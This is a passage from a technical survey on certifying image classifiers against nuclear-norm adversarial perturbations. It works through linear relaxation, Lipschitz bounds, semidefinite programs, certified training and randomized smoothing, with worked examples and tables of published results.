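1. Bound the input to each hidden unit. Unit A's weight matrix has 1 in every cell and a spectral norm of 2, so the perturbation can change A by at most 0.5 × 2 = 1, and A lies between 1 and 3. Unit B's weight matrix is the identity, with a spectral norm of 1, so B lies between −0.5 and 0.5.
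2. Replace each uncertain ReLU with a line. A is always positive, so its ReLU has no effect. B can have either sign. When the input z of a ReLU ranges from a negative number l to a positive number u, the output never exceeds u(z − l)/(u − l), the line that joins the two ends of the curve. For B, this line is 0.5B + 0.25.
3. Substitute backwards to the pixels. The lead is at least A − 0.5B − 0.25 − 0.9. In terms of the pixels, this function has a coefficient matrix with rows (0.5, 1) and (1, 0.5), and its value at the original image is 0.85.
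4. Minimise over the perturbation set. The coefficient matrix has a spectral norm of 1.5, so the perturbation can lower the function by at most 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75. The lead is therefore at least 0.10, and the certificate holds.

If a ReLU raises the lead instead of lowering it, step 2 needs a line below the curve. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope*, use a line through the origin with the same slope as the upper line. A deeper network requires repeating the procedure for each layer, because the ranges of one layer's units determine the lines for the next layer. In *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025), the backward step multiplies the coefficients from the layer above by the slopes of the lines and then by the weights to get the coefficients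 at the current layer.

The perturbation set enters only in steps 1 and 4. The table repeats the example for other balls of radius 0.5.

| Quantity | Nuclear | l_2 | l_infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest change to B | 0.50 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Linear function at the original image | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Dual norm of its coefficients | 1.50 | 1.58 | 3.00 |
| Lower bound on the lead | 0.10 | −0.04 | −0.90 |

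The l_2 calculation fails even though the l_2 ball contains no adversarial example. Darkening every pixel by 0.25 gives the smallest lead in both the nuclear and l_2 balls, which is exactly 0.10. The l_2 bound is too loose because the wider range for B raises the line in step 2. The l_infinity ball contains adversarial examples, since an attacker can turn the whole image black.

Interval arithmetic would also fail on the nuclear-norm ball. It would combine the lowest value of A with the highest value of B and get 1 − 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4, although no single perturbation in the ball produces both values.

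Wong and Kolter derive their bound from the dual of a linear program and compute it with one backward pass through a modified network. They note that switching to another l_p norm changes only the dual norm in the formula. *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement* (2024) gives this general formula and justifies it with Hölder's inequality. The same inequality holds for the nuclear and spectral norms, so the substitution is also valid for them.

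The software for such a certificate largely exists. The auto_LiRPA library, from *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020), automates the backward substitution for almost any network architecture. The paper defines the bounds for a general input set. One of its examples is the set of sentences an attacker can make by replacing words with synonyms, which is not a norm ball. Dynamic programming finds the combination of replacements that lowers the linear function most. For a nuclear-norm ball, a routine that computes spectral norms would replace the dynamic program. *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks* (2018) also allows general input sets, including convex sets and combinatorial ones such as the spanning trees of a graph.

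### Spectral norms that are safe to use

A spectral norm takes longer to compute than an l_1 or l_2 norm, and the verifier must compute one for every hidden unit whose range it bounds. The extra time is probably tolerable for small images, because the backward substitution that produces the coefficients is already slow, but it grows quickly with image size.

FWnucl uses the Lanczos algorithm to avoid a full singular value decomposition. A certifier cannot simply do the same, because such iterative methods approach the spectral norm from below. Stopping early slightly weakens an attack, but it makes a certifier underestimate the possible damage, which may lead to a false certificate. Brau and colleagues warn of the same problem in networks that use the power method to control their Lipschitz constants. They recommend Gram iteration, which approaches the spectral norm from above.

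Gram iteration starts from the l_2 norm of the matrix. It then multiplies the transpose of the matrix by the matrix, which squares all the singular values, takes the l_2 norm of the result and undoes the squaring with a root. Further rounds repeat the squaring, so the largest singular value increasingly dominates. For the weight matrix with 3 and 4 on its diagonal, the estimates are 5, 4.28 and 4.05, and the true spectral norm is 4. With a lead of 2, these estimates give radii of 0.40, 0.47 and 0.49. Each is a valid certificate, and the first is the l_2 certificate. A certifier can therefore stop whenever the radius is large enough, as long as the code rounds in the safe direction.

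Using l_2 norms for the hidden units and a spectral norm only for the final coefficients also saves time. This is valid because the l_2 ball contains the nuclear-norm ball of the same radius, but it gives a looser bound. In the small network, the bound on the lead falls from 0.10 to −0.004, just too low for a certificate.

### Valid pixel values

All of these bounds allow perturbations that would push a pixel below black or above white. This is safe, since it only enlarges the set that the certificate has to cover, but it can make the certified radius needlessly small, especially on images such as MNIST digits, where most pixels are already black.

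In the linear example, the smallest nuclear-norm change that closes the lead darkens the bottom-right pixel by 0.50. If that pixel is already black and the top-left pixel is white, the attacker's best option is to darken the top-left pixel by 0.67, so the true radius is 0.67 instead of 0.50.

A verifier can account for the limits by splitting the coefficient matrix into two parts. The lead can then drop by at most the radius times the spectral norm of the first part, plus the largest drop that the second part allows within the valid pixel ranges. In the example, the first part contains the 3 and the second contains the 4. Since the bottom-right pixel cannot get darker, the second part allows no drop, and the radius is 2/3.

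Any split gives a valid bound, and for a linear function the best split gives the exact answer. Finding the best split is a convex optimisation problem, which the verifier would have to solve separately for each set of coefficients. An l_infinity ball requires no such search, because its overlap with the valid images is another box, which the verifier finds by clipping each pixel's range.

### Lipschitz constants for the nuclear norm

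A Lipschitz certificate divides the lead by a bound on how fast the lead can change. As Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, the best such bound in l_2 on a convex domain is the gradient's largest l_2 norm. For the nuclear norm, it is the gradient's largest spectral norm.

The small network has only a few possible gradients, depending on which units are active. If only unit A is active, the gradient has 1 in every cell and a spectral norm of 2. In every other case, the spectral norm is at most 1. Dividing the lead of 1.1 by 2 gives a nuclear radius of 0.55. This radius is exact, because darkening every pixel by 0.275 brings the lead to zero.

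Larger networks have far too many combinations of active units to check. The usual shortcut is to multiply the Lipschitz constants of the layers, which gives a valid but often very loose bound. In the small network, the l_2 constants are 2.29 for the first layer and 1.41 for the output layer. Their product is 3.24, so the certified radius falls to 0.34.

The nuclear norm can improve this product only at the first layer, where the input still has the rows and columns of the image. The relevant constant there is the largest l_2 response to any rank-one pattern of size 1. It is 2.24 in the small network, which raises the radius only to 0.35. For a general first layer, computing this constant exactly is NP-hard, so a certifier would have to use an upper bound.

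Many Lipschitz networks would gain nothing from this change, because their designers make each layer's weight matrix orthogonal so that its l_2 constant is 1. A square orthogonal first layer preserves the l_2 length of every perturbation, including rank-one ones, so its constant for nuclear-norm perturbations is also 1. The product over the layers then gives the same radius for the nuclear norm as for l_2. To certify a larger radius, a certifier would have to bound the gradient of the whole network.

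Such a bound only needs to hold inside the perturbation ball. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) defines a local constant as the largest dual norm of the gradient within an l_p ball. If the lead exceeds this constant times the ball's radius, the certificate holds. The same definition applies to the nuclear norm, but computing the constant still requires a method such as linear relaxation.

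Lipschitz certificates have already been used outside the l_p norms. Brau and colleagues point out that the derivation of their certificate requires neither an l_p distance nor an image. They cite Abad Rocamora and colleagues (2025), who certify text classifiers for edit distance, so the certified radius is a number of insertions, deletions and substitutions. Most work on images still uses l_2, even when the goal is a certificate in another norm. For example, *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) starts from l_2 Lipschitz constants and converts the resulting bounds to l_infinity.

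### Semidefinite programs

A semidefinite program optimises a linear function of a matrix that must have no negative eigenvalues. *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (2018) applies semidefinite programming to ReLU networks. A ReLU with input a and output z satisfies z ≥ 0, z ≥ a and z(z − a) = 0. The relaxation replaces each product, such as z², with a new variable, collects these variables in one matrix, and requires that matrix to have no negative eigenvalues. This is weaker than requiring each entry to equal the product it replaces, but it preserves relations between units that interval bounds lose.

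The nuclear-norm ball fits into such a program exactly. A perturbation δ has nuclear norm at most ρ if and only if there are symmetric matrices P and Q such that the block matrix

[ P, δ ; δᵀ, Q ]

has no negative eigenvalues and the diagonal entries of P and Q add up to at most 2ρ. Darkening every pixel of a 2 by 2 image by 0.25, for example, has nuclear norm 0.5. Setting every entry of P and Q to 0.25 satisfies the condition, since the four diagonal entries add up to 1.

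For a 32 by 32 channel, the block matrix is 64 by 64, small compared with the network's own matrix, which has a row for every pixel and every hidden unit. The relaxation also needs limits on the squares of the pixel changes, and the l_2 inequality limits their sum to ρ². Limits on pixel values are linear and so easy to include. The difficulty is the size of the network's matrix, and Xu and colleagues note that linear relaxation usually scales much better than semidefinite programming. The 2018 paper uses the nuclear norm only in a proof about the network's matrix, not as a measure of the perturbation.

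Complete verification, which continues until it finds a proof or a counterexample, would also involve a smaller semidefinite program. *Fast and Complete* (2020) splits each uncertain ReLU into an active and an inactive case and bounds each case with linear relaxation. Once every ReLU in a case has a fixed sign, the network is linear there. The verifier can then decide the case with a linear program if the perturbation set is an l_infinity ball, but it needs a semidefinite program for a nuclear-norm ball.

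### Certified training in 2026

A verifier can certify little about a network whose training ignored certification. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) tested an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network that had 41.99% accuracy under Auto-attack at l_infinity radius 8/255. They ran α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier that combines linear relaxation with case splitting, on ten images for up to 1,000 seconds each, and it certified none of them.

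The remedy is certified training, which lowers a bound on the worst-case loss as well as the loss itself. Melis and colleagues' method, AD-CERT, combines the loss computed from interval bounds with a term that trains a new network to give the same class probabilities on attacked images as an adversarially trained network gives on clean ones. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the new network had 36.69% accuracy under Auto-attack and 35.84% certified accuracy, so the upper and lower bounds on its robust accuracy were less than one point apart. However, its clean accuracy was nearly 20 points lower than that of the adversarially trained network.

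Melis and colleagues consider only l_infinity perturbations, which they describe as standard in certified training. The table lists their results for AD-CERT. Each certificate also covers the nuclear-norm ball of the same radius, if the attacker's constraint limits either the nuclear norm of each colour channel or the sum of those norms.

| Dataset | l_infinity radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
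|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 99.25% | 98.53% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 98.85% | 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 79.21% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 53.69% | 35.84% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 40.06% | 28.19% |

These are the highest certified accuracies in Melis and colleagues' comparison, except on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where SortNet reached 40.39%. SortNet is a network with a special architecture and an l_infinity Lipschitz constant of 1.

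AD-CERT's lead over other ReLU networks is small, averaging 0.37 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet. A second AD-CERT result at 8/255 was 0.24 points lower than the first. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) tunes each method across the whole trade-off between clean and certified accuracy. It finds that recent progress is much smaller than earlier papers suggested, especially at larger radii, and that no single method is best everywhere.

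Lipschitz networks mostly target l_2 and are faster to certify because one pass through the network gives the radius. Brau and colleagues report that extra training images from a generative model can raise certified accuracy by up to 8 points. Doubling the training set on CIFAR-10 adds about 5 points. Standard attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

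Training a network for nuclear-norm certificates would require some care with the interval bounds, because the smallest set of pixel ranges that contains a nuclear-norm ball of radius ρ lets every pixel change by ρ at once. On a 32 by 32 channel, such a uniform change has nuclear norm 32ρ. Bounding the first layer's units with spectral norms would help, but in a convolutional network each unit takes input from only a small patch of the image. Each unit's range would therefore be computed as if the attacker concentrated the whole perturbation on that patch.

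The training method SABR suggests a way around this. It finds an adversarial example inside the perturbation set and computes interval bounds only for a small box around it. For a nuclear-norm ball, FWnucl could be used to find the example. The small box does not cover the whole ball, so the training loss would no longer be a guaranteed bound. The certificate would have to come from a separate verification step after training, as with SABR.

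### Certificates for several norms at once

A network certified for one l_p norm may have almost no guarantee for another. Croce and Hein trained networks to have large linear regions in both l_1 and l_infinity, then certified each image for the union of an l_1, an l_2 and an l_infinity ball, none of which contained another. The table gives their results on 1,000 test images per dataset, except clean accuracy, which is for the full test set.

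| Dataset | Radii (l_1; l_2; l_infinity) | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1; 0.3; 0.1 | 96.96% | 87.6% | 79.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1; 0.3; 0.1 | 81.43% | 56.5% | 47.1% |
| German traffic signs | 3; 0.2; 4/255 | 84.02% | 48.4% | 47.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2; 0.1; 2/255 | 53.04% | 36.2% | 35.4% |

On traffic signs and CIFAR-10, the attacks and certificates determine the true robust accuracy to within less than one percentage point. Most of the other training methods that Croce and Hein tested had zero or near-zero certified accuracy for the union. These included adversarial training on all three norms at once, which did well against attacks but produced networks that the verifiers could not certify.

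*Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* (Jiang, Cheung and Singh, 2024) presents CURE as the first deterministic framework for certifying several norms, although Croce and Hein's earlier certificates are also deterministic. CURE extends SABR to two norms. For each image, it finds an l_2 and an l_infinity adversarial example, computes interval bounds around both and trains on the worse result. It also penalises differences between the margins under the two norms, so that improving one is less likely to damage the other. This penalty added 6.8 points to the certified accuracy for the union on CIFAR-10.

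The next table shows certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 at l_infinity radius 8/255, l_2 radius 0.5 and l_1 radius 1.

| Training | Clean accuracy | l_infinity | l_2 | l_1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l_infinity only | 51.8% | 36.3% | 6.0% | 3.8% | 3.5% |
| l_2 only | 78.6% | 0.0% | 56.5% | 75.8% | 0.0% |
| CURE, from scratch | 49.5% | 34.2% | 28.1% | 32.0% | 26.3% |
| CURE, fine-tuned from an l_infinity network | 40.2% | 30.2% | 30.8% | 34.8% | 29.3% |

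CURE greatly improves the guarantee for the union, but the fine-tuned network has much lower clean accuracy than either single-norm network. On MNIST, certified accuracy for the union was 38.5% with l_infinity training and 70.5% with CURE. The abstract gives this improvement as "to 32.0%", but 32.0 is the gain in percentage points.

The TinyImageNet results are less certain. The best version of CURE certified 23.5% of images for the union, compared with 12.9% for l_infinity training. Nearly all certified accuracies for that dataset are multiples of 1/170, which suggests that Jiang and colleagues tested only 170 images. If so, each figure has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, too large to rank the versions of CURE reliably.

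CURE networks also did better than single-norm networks on certificates for some rotations and small patches, neither of which appeared in their training.

Neither method includes a nuclear-norm ball in the union, but an l_2 certificate also covers the nuclear-norm ball of the same radius. On MNIST, Jiang and colleagues' l_2-trained network had a certified accuracy of 94.5% at l_2 radius 1. Its certified accuracy at nuclear radius 1 is therefore at least that high, although nobody trained or tested it for that norm. A separate nuclear-norm certificate would be useful only at radii above the certified l_2 radius.

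## Certificates from averaging over random noise

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) points out that the guarantee from randomized smoothing depends only on the winning class's share of the vote, the noise level and the size of the perturbation. Gaussian noise suits l_2 balls and other noise distributions suit other perturbation sets, so a natural step is to look for noise that suits the nuclear-norm ball.

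Such noise is hardly better than Gaussian noise. A much larger nuclear-norm guarantee requires more information about the classifier than the vote provides.

### How fast a wrong region can grow

Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, developed a theory of smoothing for any noise distribution and any norm. Suppose the classifier returns the winning class with probability ρ under the noise. The region of inputs with any other label then has probability 1 − ρ. If an attacker shifts the image by v, the noise shifts with it, and the wrong region may capture more of the noise. The growth function gives the worst case:

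G(p, v) = the largest probability, after a shift by v, of any region that had probability p before the shift.

The prediction is safe if G(1 − ρ, v) is below one half for every v in the perturbation set.

For example, an input might be a single pixel with noise spread evenly between −1 and 1, where the classifier labels 90% of the noisy copies correctly. Shifting the pixel by 0.2 moves a tenth of the noisy copies to values they could not reach before. In the worst case, the classifier mislabels all of these, which raises the share of wrong labels from 10% to 20%. That share reaches 50% at a shift of 0.8, which is the certified radius.

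The growth function is difficult to compute for most kinds of noise, so Yang and colleagues also offer a "differential method" that needs only its behaviour under tiny shifts. Let g(p) be the fastest rate at which a region of probability p can grow per unit of perturbation, in the worst direction. The certified radius is then at least

R = ∫ dp / g(p), taken from p = 1 − ρ to p = ½.

The integral works like a travel time, with g as the speed. In the single-pixel example, the speed is always ½ and the wrong share has to rise by 0.4, so R = 0.4 / ½ = 0.8. For Gaussian noise and the l_2 norm, the integral gives the formula of Cohen and colleagues. In the case that Yang and colleagues plotted, the method gave almost exactly the same radii as the full growth function at the high dimensions of images.

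The norm only determines which directions to check. For a tiny shift, the growth of a region is linear in the shift, so the worst direction is always an extreme point of the norm ball, such as a single-pixel change for l_1 or a rank-one pattern for the nuclear norm.

### Cube-shaped noise for l_1 attacks

If the noise is uniform over a convex region and the region shifts slightly, the amount of noise that falls outside the original region is proportional to the size of the region's projection along the direction of the shift. A good shape therefore has small projections along all of the attacker's extreme directions.

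Yang and colleagues prove that the best shape for the noise, when the attacker's ball is sufficiently symmetric, is the ball's Wulff crystal. This crystal is the unit ball of the norm dual to N, where N(x) is the average absolute value of the inner product between x and a randomly chosen extreme point of the attacker's ball.

For l_1 attacks, N is a multiple of the l_1 norm, so the crystal is a cube, and each pixel gets independent uniform noise. In high dimensions, single-pixel changes can make the wrong region grow 1.65 times as fast with uniform noise from a Euclidean ball of the same volume as with the cube, and 2.72 times as fast with an l_1 ball. For l_2 attacks, the crystal is a Euclidean ball.

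The theorem for general noise covers only inputs where the correct class gets just over half the vote. The table shows how much this restriction matters, using the published formulas for l_1 radii under noise with a standard deviation of 1 in each pixel.

| Vote for the winning class | Uniform cube noise | Gaussian noise | Laplace noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 90% | 1.39 | 1.28 | 1.14 |
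| 99% | 1.70 | 2.33 | 2.77 |

Uniform noise is best for close votes, but it is worst for near-unanimous ones because its radius cannot exceed 1.73 at this noise level. Laplace noise, which has heavier tails than Gaussian noise, was the previous standard for l_1 certificates.

Uniform noise did much better than Laplace noise at every radius tested. The next table gives certified accuracy at the best noise level for each radius. Stability training penalises a network for changing its class probabilities when noise is added.

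| Dataset and noise | l_1 radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 2 | Radius 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, Laplace | 48% | 40% | 26% | 14% |
| ImageNet, uniform | 55% | 49% | 42% | 25% |
| ImageNet, uniform with stability training | 60% | 55% | 48% | 39% |
| CIFAR-10, Laplace | 61% | 39% | 16% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, uniform | 70% | 59% | 43% | 18% |
| CIFAR-10, uniform with stability training | 70% | 60% | 47% | 28% |

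Geometry explains only part of this improvement, and Yang and colleagues attribute much more of it to how well the networks learn under uniform noise. A simple fully connected network reached the same accuracy with all three kinds of noise at a given strength, but a convolutional network learned better with uniform noise. Applying a fixed rotation to the noise, which mixed the values of different pixels, removed this advantage. A noise shape with better theoretical radii may therefore still perform worse than one under which the network learns more easily.

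### The best noise for nuclear-norm attacks

The calculations below extend Yang and colleagues' theory to the nuclear norm on one 32 by 32 channel. Yang and colleagues do not apply it to that norm, and these calculations are unpublished.

With Gaussian noise, the growth function depends only on the l_2 length of the shift. *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates* (2022) gives the matrix version of this certificate in the Frobenius norm and notes that no better certificate is possible from the vote alone. A rank-one perturbation has equal nuclear and l_2 norms, so the largest nuclear-norm ball that the vote can certify has the same radius as the l_2 ball.

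Noise whose shape doesn't suit the norm certifies a much smaller radius. With cube noise of standard deviation 1 and a vote of 90%, the certified l_1 radius is 1.39, but a flat change with a nuclear norm of only 0.055 defeats the worst-case classifier. The change shifts each pixel's noise range very slightly, and over 1,024 pixels these shifts push 40% of the noise outside the original cube. Gaussian noise of the same standard deviation certifies a nuclear radius of 1.28.

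The Wulff crystal for the nuclear-norm ball comes from the norm

N(X) = the average of |uᵀXv| over independent random unit vectors u and v.

Averaging over v first leaves a constant times the average length of Xᵀu. If all the singular values of X are equal, this length is the same for every u. If X has rank one, the length varies with how closely u lines up with one profile, and this variation lowers the average. Among matrices with the same l_2 norm, N is therefore largest when the singular values are equal and smallest when the rank is one. On a 32 by 32 grid, the smallest value is 80% of the largest, and on larger grids the ratio approaches √(2/π), also about 80%.

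So N is within about 20% of a multiple of the l_2 norm, and the crystal is close to a Euclidean ball. The crystal extends about 24% further along patterns with equal singular values than along rank-one patterns.

This limits how much reshaping the noise can help. The attacker's best rank-one direction is at least as good as the average one, and the average growth rate is proportional to the integral of N, evaluated at the unit normal, over the surface of the noise region. On unit vectors, N never falls below 80% of its maximum, and a Euclidean ball has the smallest surface area for its volume. Therefore, for inputs with a vote just above one half, replacing a Euclidean ball with another noise shape of the same volume cannot increase the certified radius by more than about 25%.

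The actual gain is probably below 1%. Nearly every direction in a space of 1,024 dimensions is a scrambled, full-rank pattern, for which N is about 99% of its maximum, so the crystal differs noticeably from the Euclidean ball in only a tiny fraction of directions. Yang and colleagues similarly found, using a partly heuristic calculation, that a Euclidean ball does almost as well as the l_infinity crystal against l_infinity attacks in high dimensions, even though the distance from the crystal's centre to its surface varies by a factor of up to 1.41.

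The simple bound is weaker for colour images, allowing a gain of up to a factor of about 2.1 if the attacker's limit applies to the sum of the three channels' nuclear norms. Comparing the volumes of the crystal and the ball still suggests that the real gain is below 1%.

Unlike these limits, the claim that the crystal is the best shape requires the ball to have a special symmetry. The formal theorems assume a polytope with finitely many corners, whose symmetries can carry any corner to any other. The nuclear-norm ball has infinitely many extreme points, so the theorems as written do not cover it. It does have the necessary symmetry, because rotating the row and column profiles turns any rank-one pattern into any other of the same size without changing any nuclear norm. Averaging over random unit vectors instead of corners appears to be enough to extend the proof. Yang and colleagues treat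 the l_2 ball in the same way, counting its whole surface as extreme points.

### A limit on all vote-based certificates

Very wide noise makes any classifier stable, but it also hides the image. Yang and colleagues therefore consider what radius is possible if the noise must leave different images distinguishable. Their theorem covers noise of any shape, including noise that changes from image to image, and imposes two conditions:

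1. If two images are less than ε apart and a region has probability at least ½ + s under the noise around one of them, it has probability at least ½ under the noise around the other.
2. If two images are at least 1 apart, the probability of some region differs by at least ℓ between them.

The first condition is a certificate of radius ε for a vote of ½ + s. The second is a minimal requirement for accuracy. When s/ℓ is small enough, the two together imply

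ε ≤ K · (s/ℓ)^(1/4) / C₂,

where K is a fixed number and C₂ is the cotype-2 constant of the norm.

Cotype compares the average norm of a sum of vectors, each given a random sign, with the norms of the vectors themselves. The constant C₂ is the smallest number for which this average is always at least 1/C₂ times the square root of the sum of the squared norms. In l_infinity, changes of size 1 to d different pixels add up to a vector of norm 1, whatever their signs, while the square root of the sum of their squared norms is √d. C₂ is therefore at least √d, and the certified radius has to shrink like 1/√d as images grow. For l_1 and l_2, C₂ stays bounded. Gaussian smoothing matches the cotype limit on the radius for every l_p norm, up to a constant factor.

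For the nuclear norm, C₂ is also bounded by a constant that does not depend on the size of the matrix. *The Sharp Scale Inequality for the Schatten Trace Class* (Jiao, Luo and Wu, 2026) and *Approximation, Gelfand, and Kolmogorov numbers of Schatten class embeddings* (2021) both credit this result to Tomczak-Jaegermann. The theorem therefore allows a nuclear radius that does not shrink as images grow, but it gives only an upper limit and does not show that any noise reaches it.

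Two published results together imply that no noise can certify a fixed radius in the nuclear norm on arbitrarily large images, although neither paper draws this conclusion. Andoni, Krauthgamer and Razenshteyn (2014), in *Sketching and Embedding are Equivalent for Norms*, cite a 1978 theorem by Pisier on maps from n by n matrices, measured in the nuclear norm, to vectors measured in l_1. Any such map has distortion of at least a constant times √n, meaning that it stretches some distances that much more than others. The proof by Yang and colleagues converts a noise scheme that is useful at radius ε into a map of nearly this kind, with distortion proportional to 1/ε. A refinement from Andoni and colleagues makes the target exactly l_1 but increases the distortion by a factor of log n. The radius ε can therefore be at most of order log(n)/√n.

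Gaussian noise comes within that logarithmic factor. If the difference between two images has equal singular values, the images can be 1 apart in the nuclear norm but only 1/√n apart in l_2. To keep such images distinguishable, σ must shrink in proportion to 1/√n, and the certified radius shrinks with it. For n = 32 and ℓ = 0.5, σ can be at most 0.13.

These limits are less restrictive in practice than they sound. For the nuclear norm, the accuracy condition, which Yang and colleagues call very mild, requires the noise to preserve faint, scrambled differences that no image classifier needs. With σ = 0.5, for the pair of images at nuclear distance 1 that is hardest to tell apart, the probabilities of landing in any given region after noise is added differ by at most 14 percentage points. Yet the smoothed CIFAR-10 networks that Kazemi and colleagues attacked had certified accuracies of 50%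 to 56% at radius 0.25 with this noise. The proof also requires s/ℓ to be at most 1/162. Since ℓ cannot exceed 1, the proof directly covers only votes up to about 50.6%.

### Adding the gradient to the vote

Yang and colleagues suggest getting around their limit by collecting more information about the classifier or by making better use of the fact that it has more than two classes. They mention an earlier algorithm by Dvijotham and colleagues that gathers many more statistics about the classifier but takes 100 times as long as one that uses only the vote.

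*Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (2020) uses the gradient of the smoothed classifier's vote as well as the vote itself. Only some of the classifiers that produce a given vote also produce the measured gradient, so the worst case is less severe. The paper derives certificates for l_1, l_2 and l_infinity balls, and for perturbations restricted to a subspace. For l_1, it finds a safe distance along each single-pixel direction and uses the smallest as the radius. The whole ball is safe because it is the convex hull of the points at that distance along those directions.

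The same reasoning should work for the nuclear norm, with rank-one patterns in place of single-pixel changes and the gradient's spectral norm as the dual norm. If σ is 0.5, the vote is 90%, and the gradient has the largest l_2 norm possible for that vote, the classifier must have a flat boundary perpendicular to the gradient. If the gradient is then a random pattern of signs on a 32 by 32 grid, the nuclear radius rises from 0.64 to about 1.9, the same threefold gain as for a linear model. The radius stays at 0.64 if the gradient has rank one. A real network will usually have a smaller gradient, which leaves more classifiers possible.

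A certifier can also test the classifier under several kinds of noise. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) defines the resulting certificate as the worst case over all classifiers that respond in the same way as the one tested to every noise distribution in a chosen family. It compares this with a "perfect" certificate, which uses full knowledge of the classifier. The difference between the two measures how much is lost by treating the network as a black box. The paper works with Euclidean balls, but its definitions also apply to a nuclear-norm ball.

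### Different noise for each pixel

Ordinary smoothing uses the same noise level for every pixel, so the nearest decision boundary limits the certified radius in all directions. In *ANCER*, Eiras, Alfarra and colleagues (2021) vary the noise level between pixels and choose the levels separately for each image. The certified set is an ellipsoid for Gaussian noise and a stretched l_1 ball for uniform noise.

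For two pixels with noise levels of 0.25 and 1 and a vote of 90%, the ellipsoid extends 0.32 along the first axis and 1.28 along the second. The largest l_2 ball inside it has a radius of 0.32. To compare sets of different shapes, Eiras and colleagues use a "proxy radius" based on volume, which is 0.64 for this ellipsoid. They regard one certificate as strictly better than another only if its set contains the other's.

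On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they report larger certified volumes than earlier methods, and better l_1 and l_2 certified accuracy than other methods that adapt the noise to the image. Because of this adaptation, two nearby images could get different noise and contradictory certificates, so the method has to keep a memory of earlier inputs to prevent this. A large volume also does not protect against an attacker who can choose the ellipsoid's narrow direction.

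For nuclear-norm attacks, noise that only varies in scale between pixels certifies no larger a radius than that of the largest l_2 ball inside the certified ellipsoid. A single-pixel change has equal nuclear and l_2 norms, so an attacker can always change the pixel with the least noise.

Correlated noise could do better than noise that is independent across pixels. The theory of Eiras and colleagues allows it, although they use independent noise for efficiency. Suppose that a classifier for 32 by 32 images tolerates noise of standard deviation 1 in every direction except one, a pattern that changes the 32 diagonal pixels equally. If the noise along that pattern has standard deviation 0.25 and the top class gets 90% of the vote, the l_2 radius is 0.32. The nuclear radius is larger, about 1.06, because a rank-one perturbation can overlap only slightly with the diagonal pattern. Noise of standard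 deviation 1 in every direction would give 1.28 with the same vote, so correlated noise helps only if the classifier cannot tolerate more noise along the pattern.

The theorem behind *ANCER* is a Lipschitz certificate that applies to any norm, including the nuclear norm. But with Gaussian noise and no other knowledge of the network, the gradient of a smoothed score might have rank one, so the theorem gives the same radius for the nuclear norm as for l_2.

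### Noise confined to a subspace

Photographs occupy only a small part of pixel space, and Awasthi and colleagues rely on this to reduce the accuracy lost to noise. They use principal component analysis to find the 200 most important patterns in each colour channel of the training images, project every input onto those patterns, and add noise only within that subspace. Each channel has 1,024 pixels, so noise confined to 200 directions can be √(1,024/200), or about 2.26, times as strong in each direction and still have the same total length as noise added to every pixel.

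They obtained good results with about half of that increase. This makes the noise about 1.13 times as strong in each direction, which raises the certified radius for a given vote. Its total length is still half that of ordinary noise, which makes classification easier.

Awasthi and colleagues compared this method with adversarially trained smoothing, using a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10. Among networks with certified accuracy of at least 35% at l_2 radius 1, this method reached about 65% accuracy without an attack, compared with about 50% for the earlier method. At very small radii the earlier method was better, because the projection discards some useful detail. Training took almost the same time, 21.29 seconds per pass through the data instead of 21.27. Learning the projection together with the network made no significant difference.

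The certified set is larger than the published l_2 ball. The network never receives the part of a perturbation that lies outside the subspace, so the certificate covers every perturbation whose projection onto the subspace is short enough. This set is unbounded in the discarded directions, so its volume in pixel space is infinite unless the certifier counts only valid images. Volume is therefore a misleading measure of protection against an attacker who stays inside the subspace.

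The projection helps against nuclear-norm attacks only to the extent that it removes part of every rank-one pattern. If some rank-one pattern lies entirely within the subspace, the nuclear radius is the same as the l_2 radius. The two radii are probably close for photographs, because their main components tend to be smooth and a uniform change in brightness, which is rank-one, should pass through the projection almost unchanged. Using a subspace that excluded rank-one patterns would give a larger certified nuclear radius, but it would also discard much of what makes photographs recognisable.

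Awasthi and colleagues also use the projection for l_infinity certificates. The usual conversion divides an l_2 radius by the square root of the number of inputs, n. With projection onto r dimensions, the divisor is the largest l_2 length that a perturbation of l_infinity size 1 can have after projection, which is between √r and √n. For one channel with r = 200, the divisor is between 14.1 and 32, so the best possible projection would increase the l_infinity radius by a factor of 2.26.

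Computing the divisor exactly is NP-hard, so they solve a semidefinite relaxation that overestimates its square by a factor of at most π/2. Their algorithm gives a valid upper bound at every step, so stopping early makes the certificate smaller but still valid. They apply it to images in the discrete cosine basis, which represents an image by its spatial frequencies. The resulting l_infinity certificate limits the change in each frequency coefficient instead of each pixel. At the same radius, an attacker who concentrates on one frequency therefore faces a different limit from one who concentrates on one pixel.

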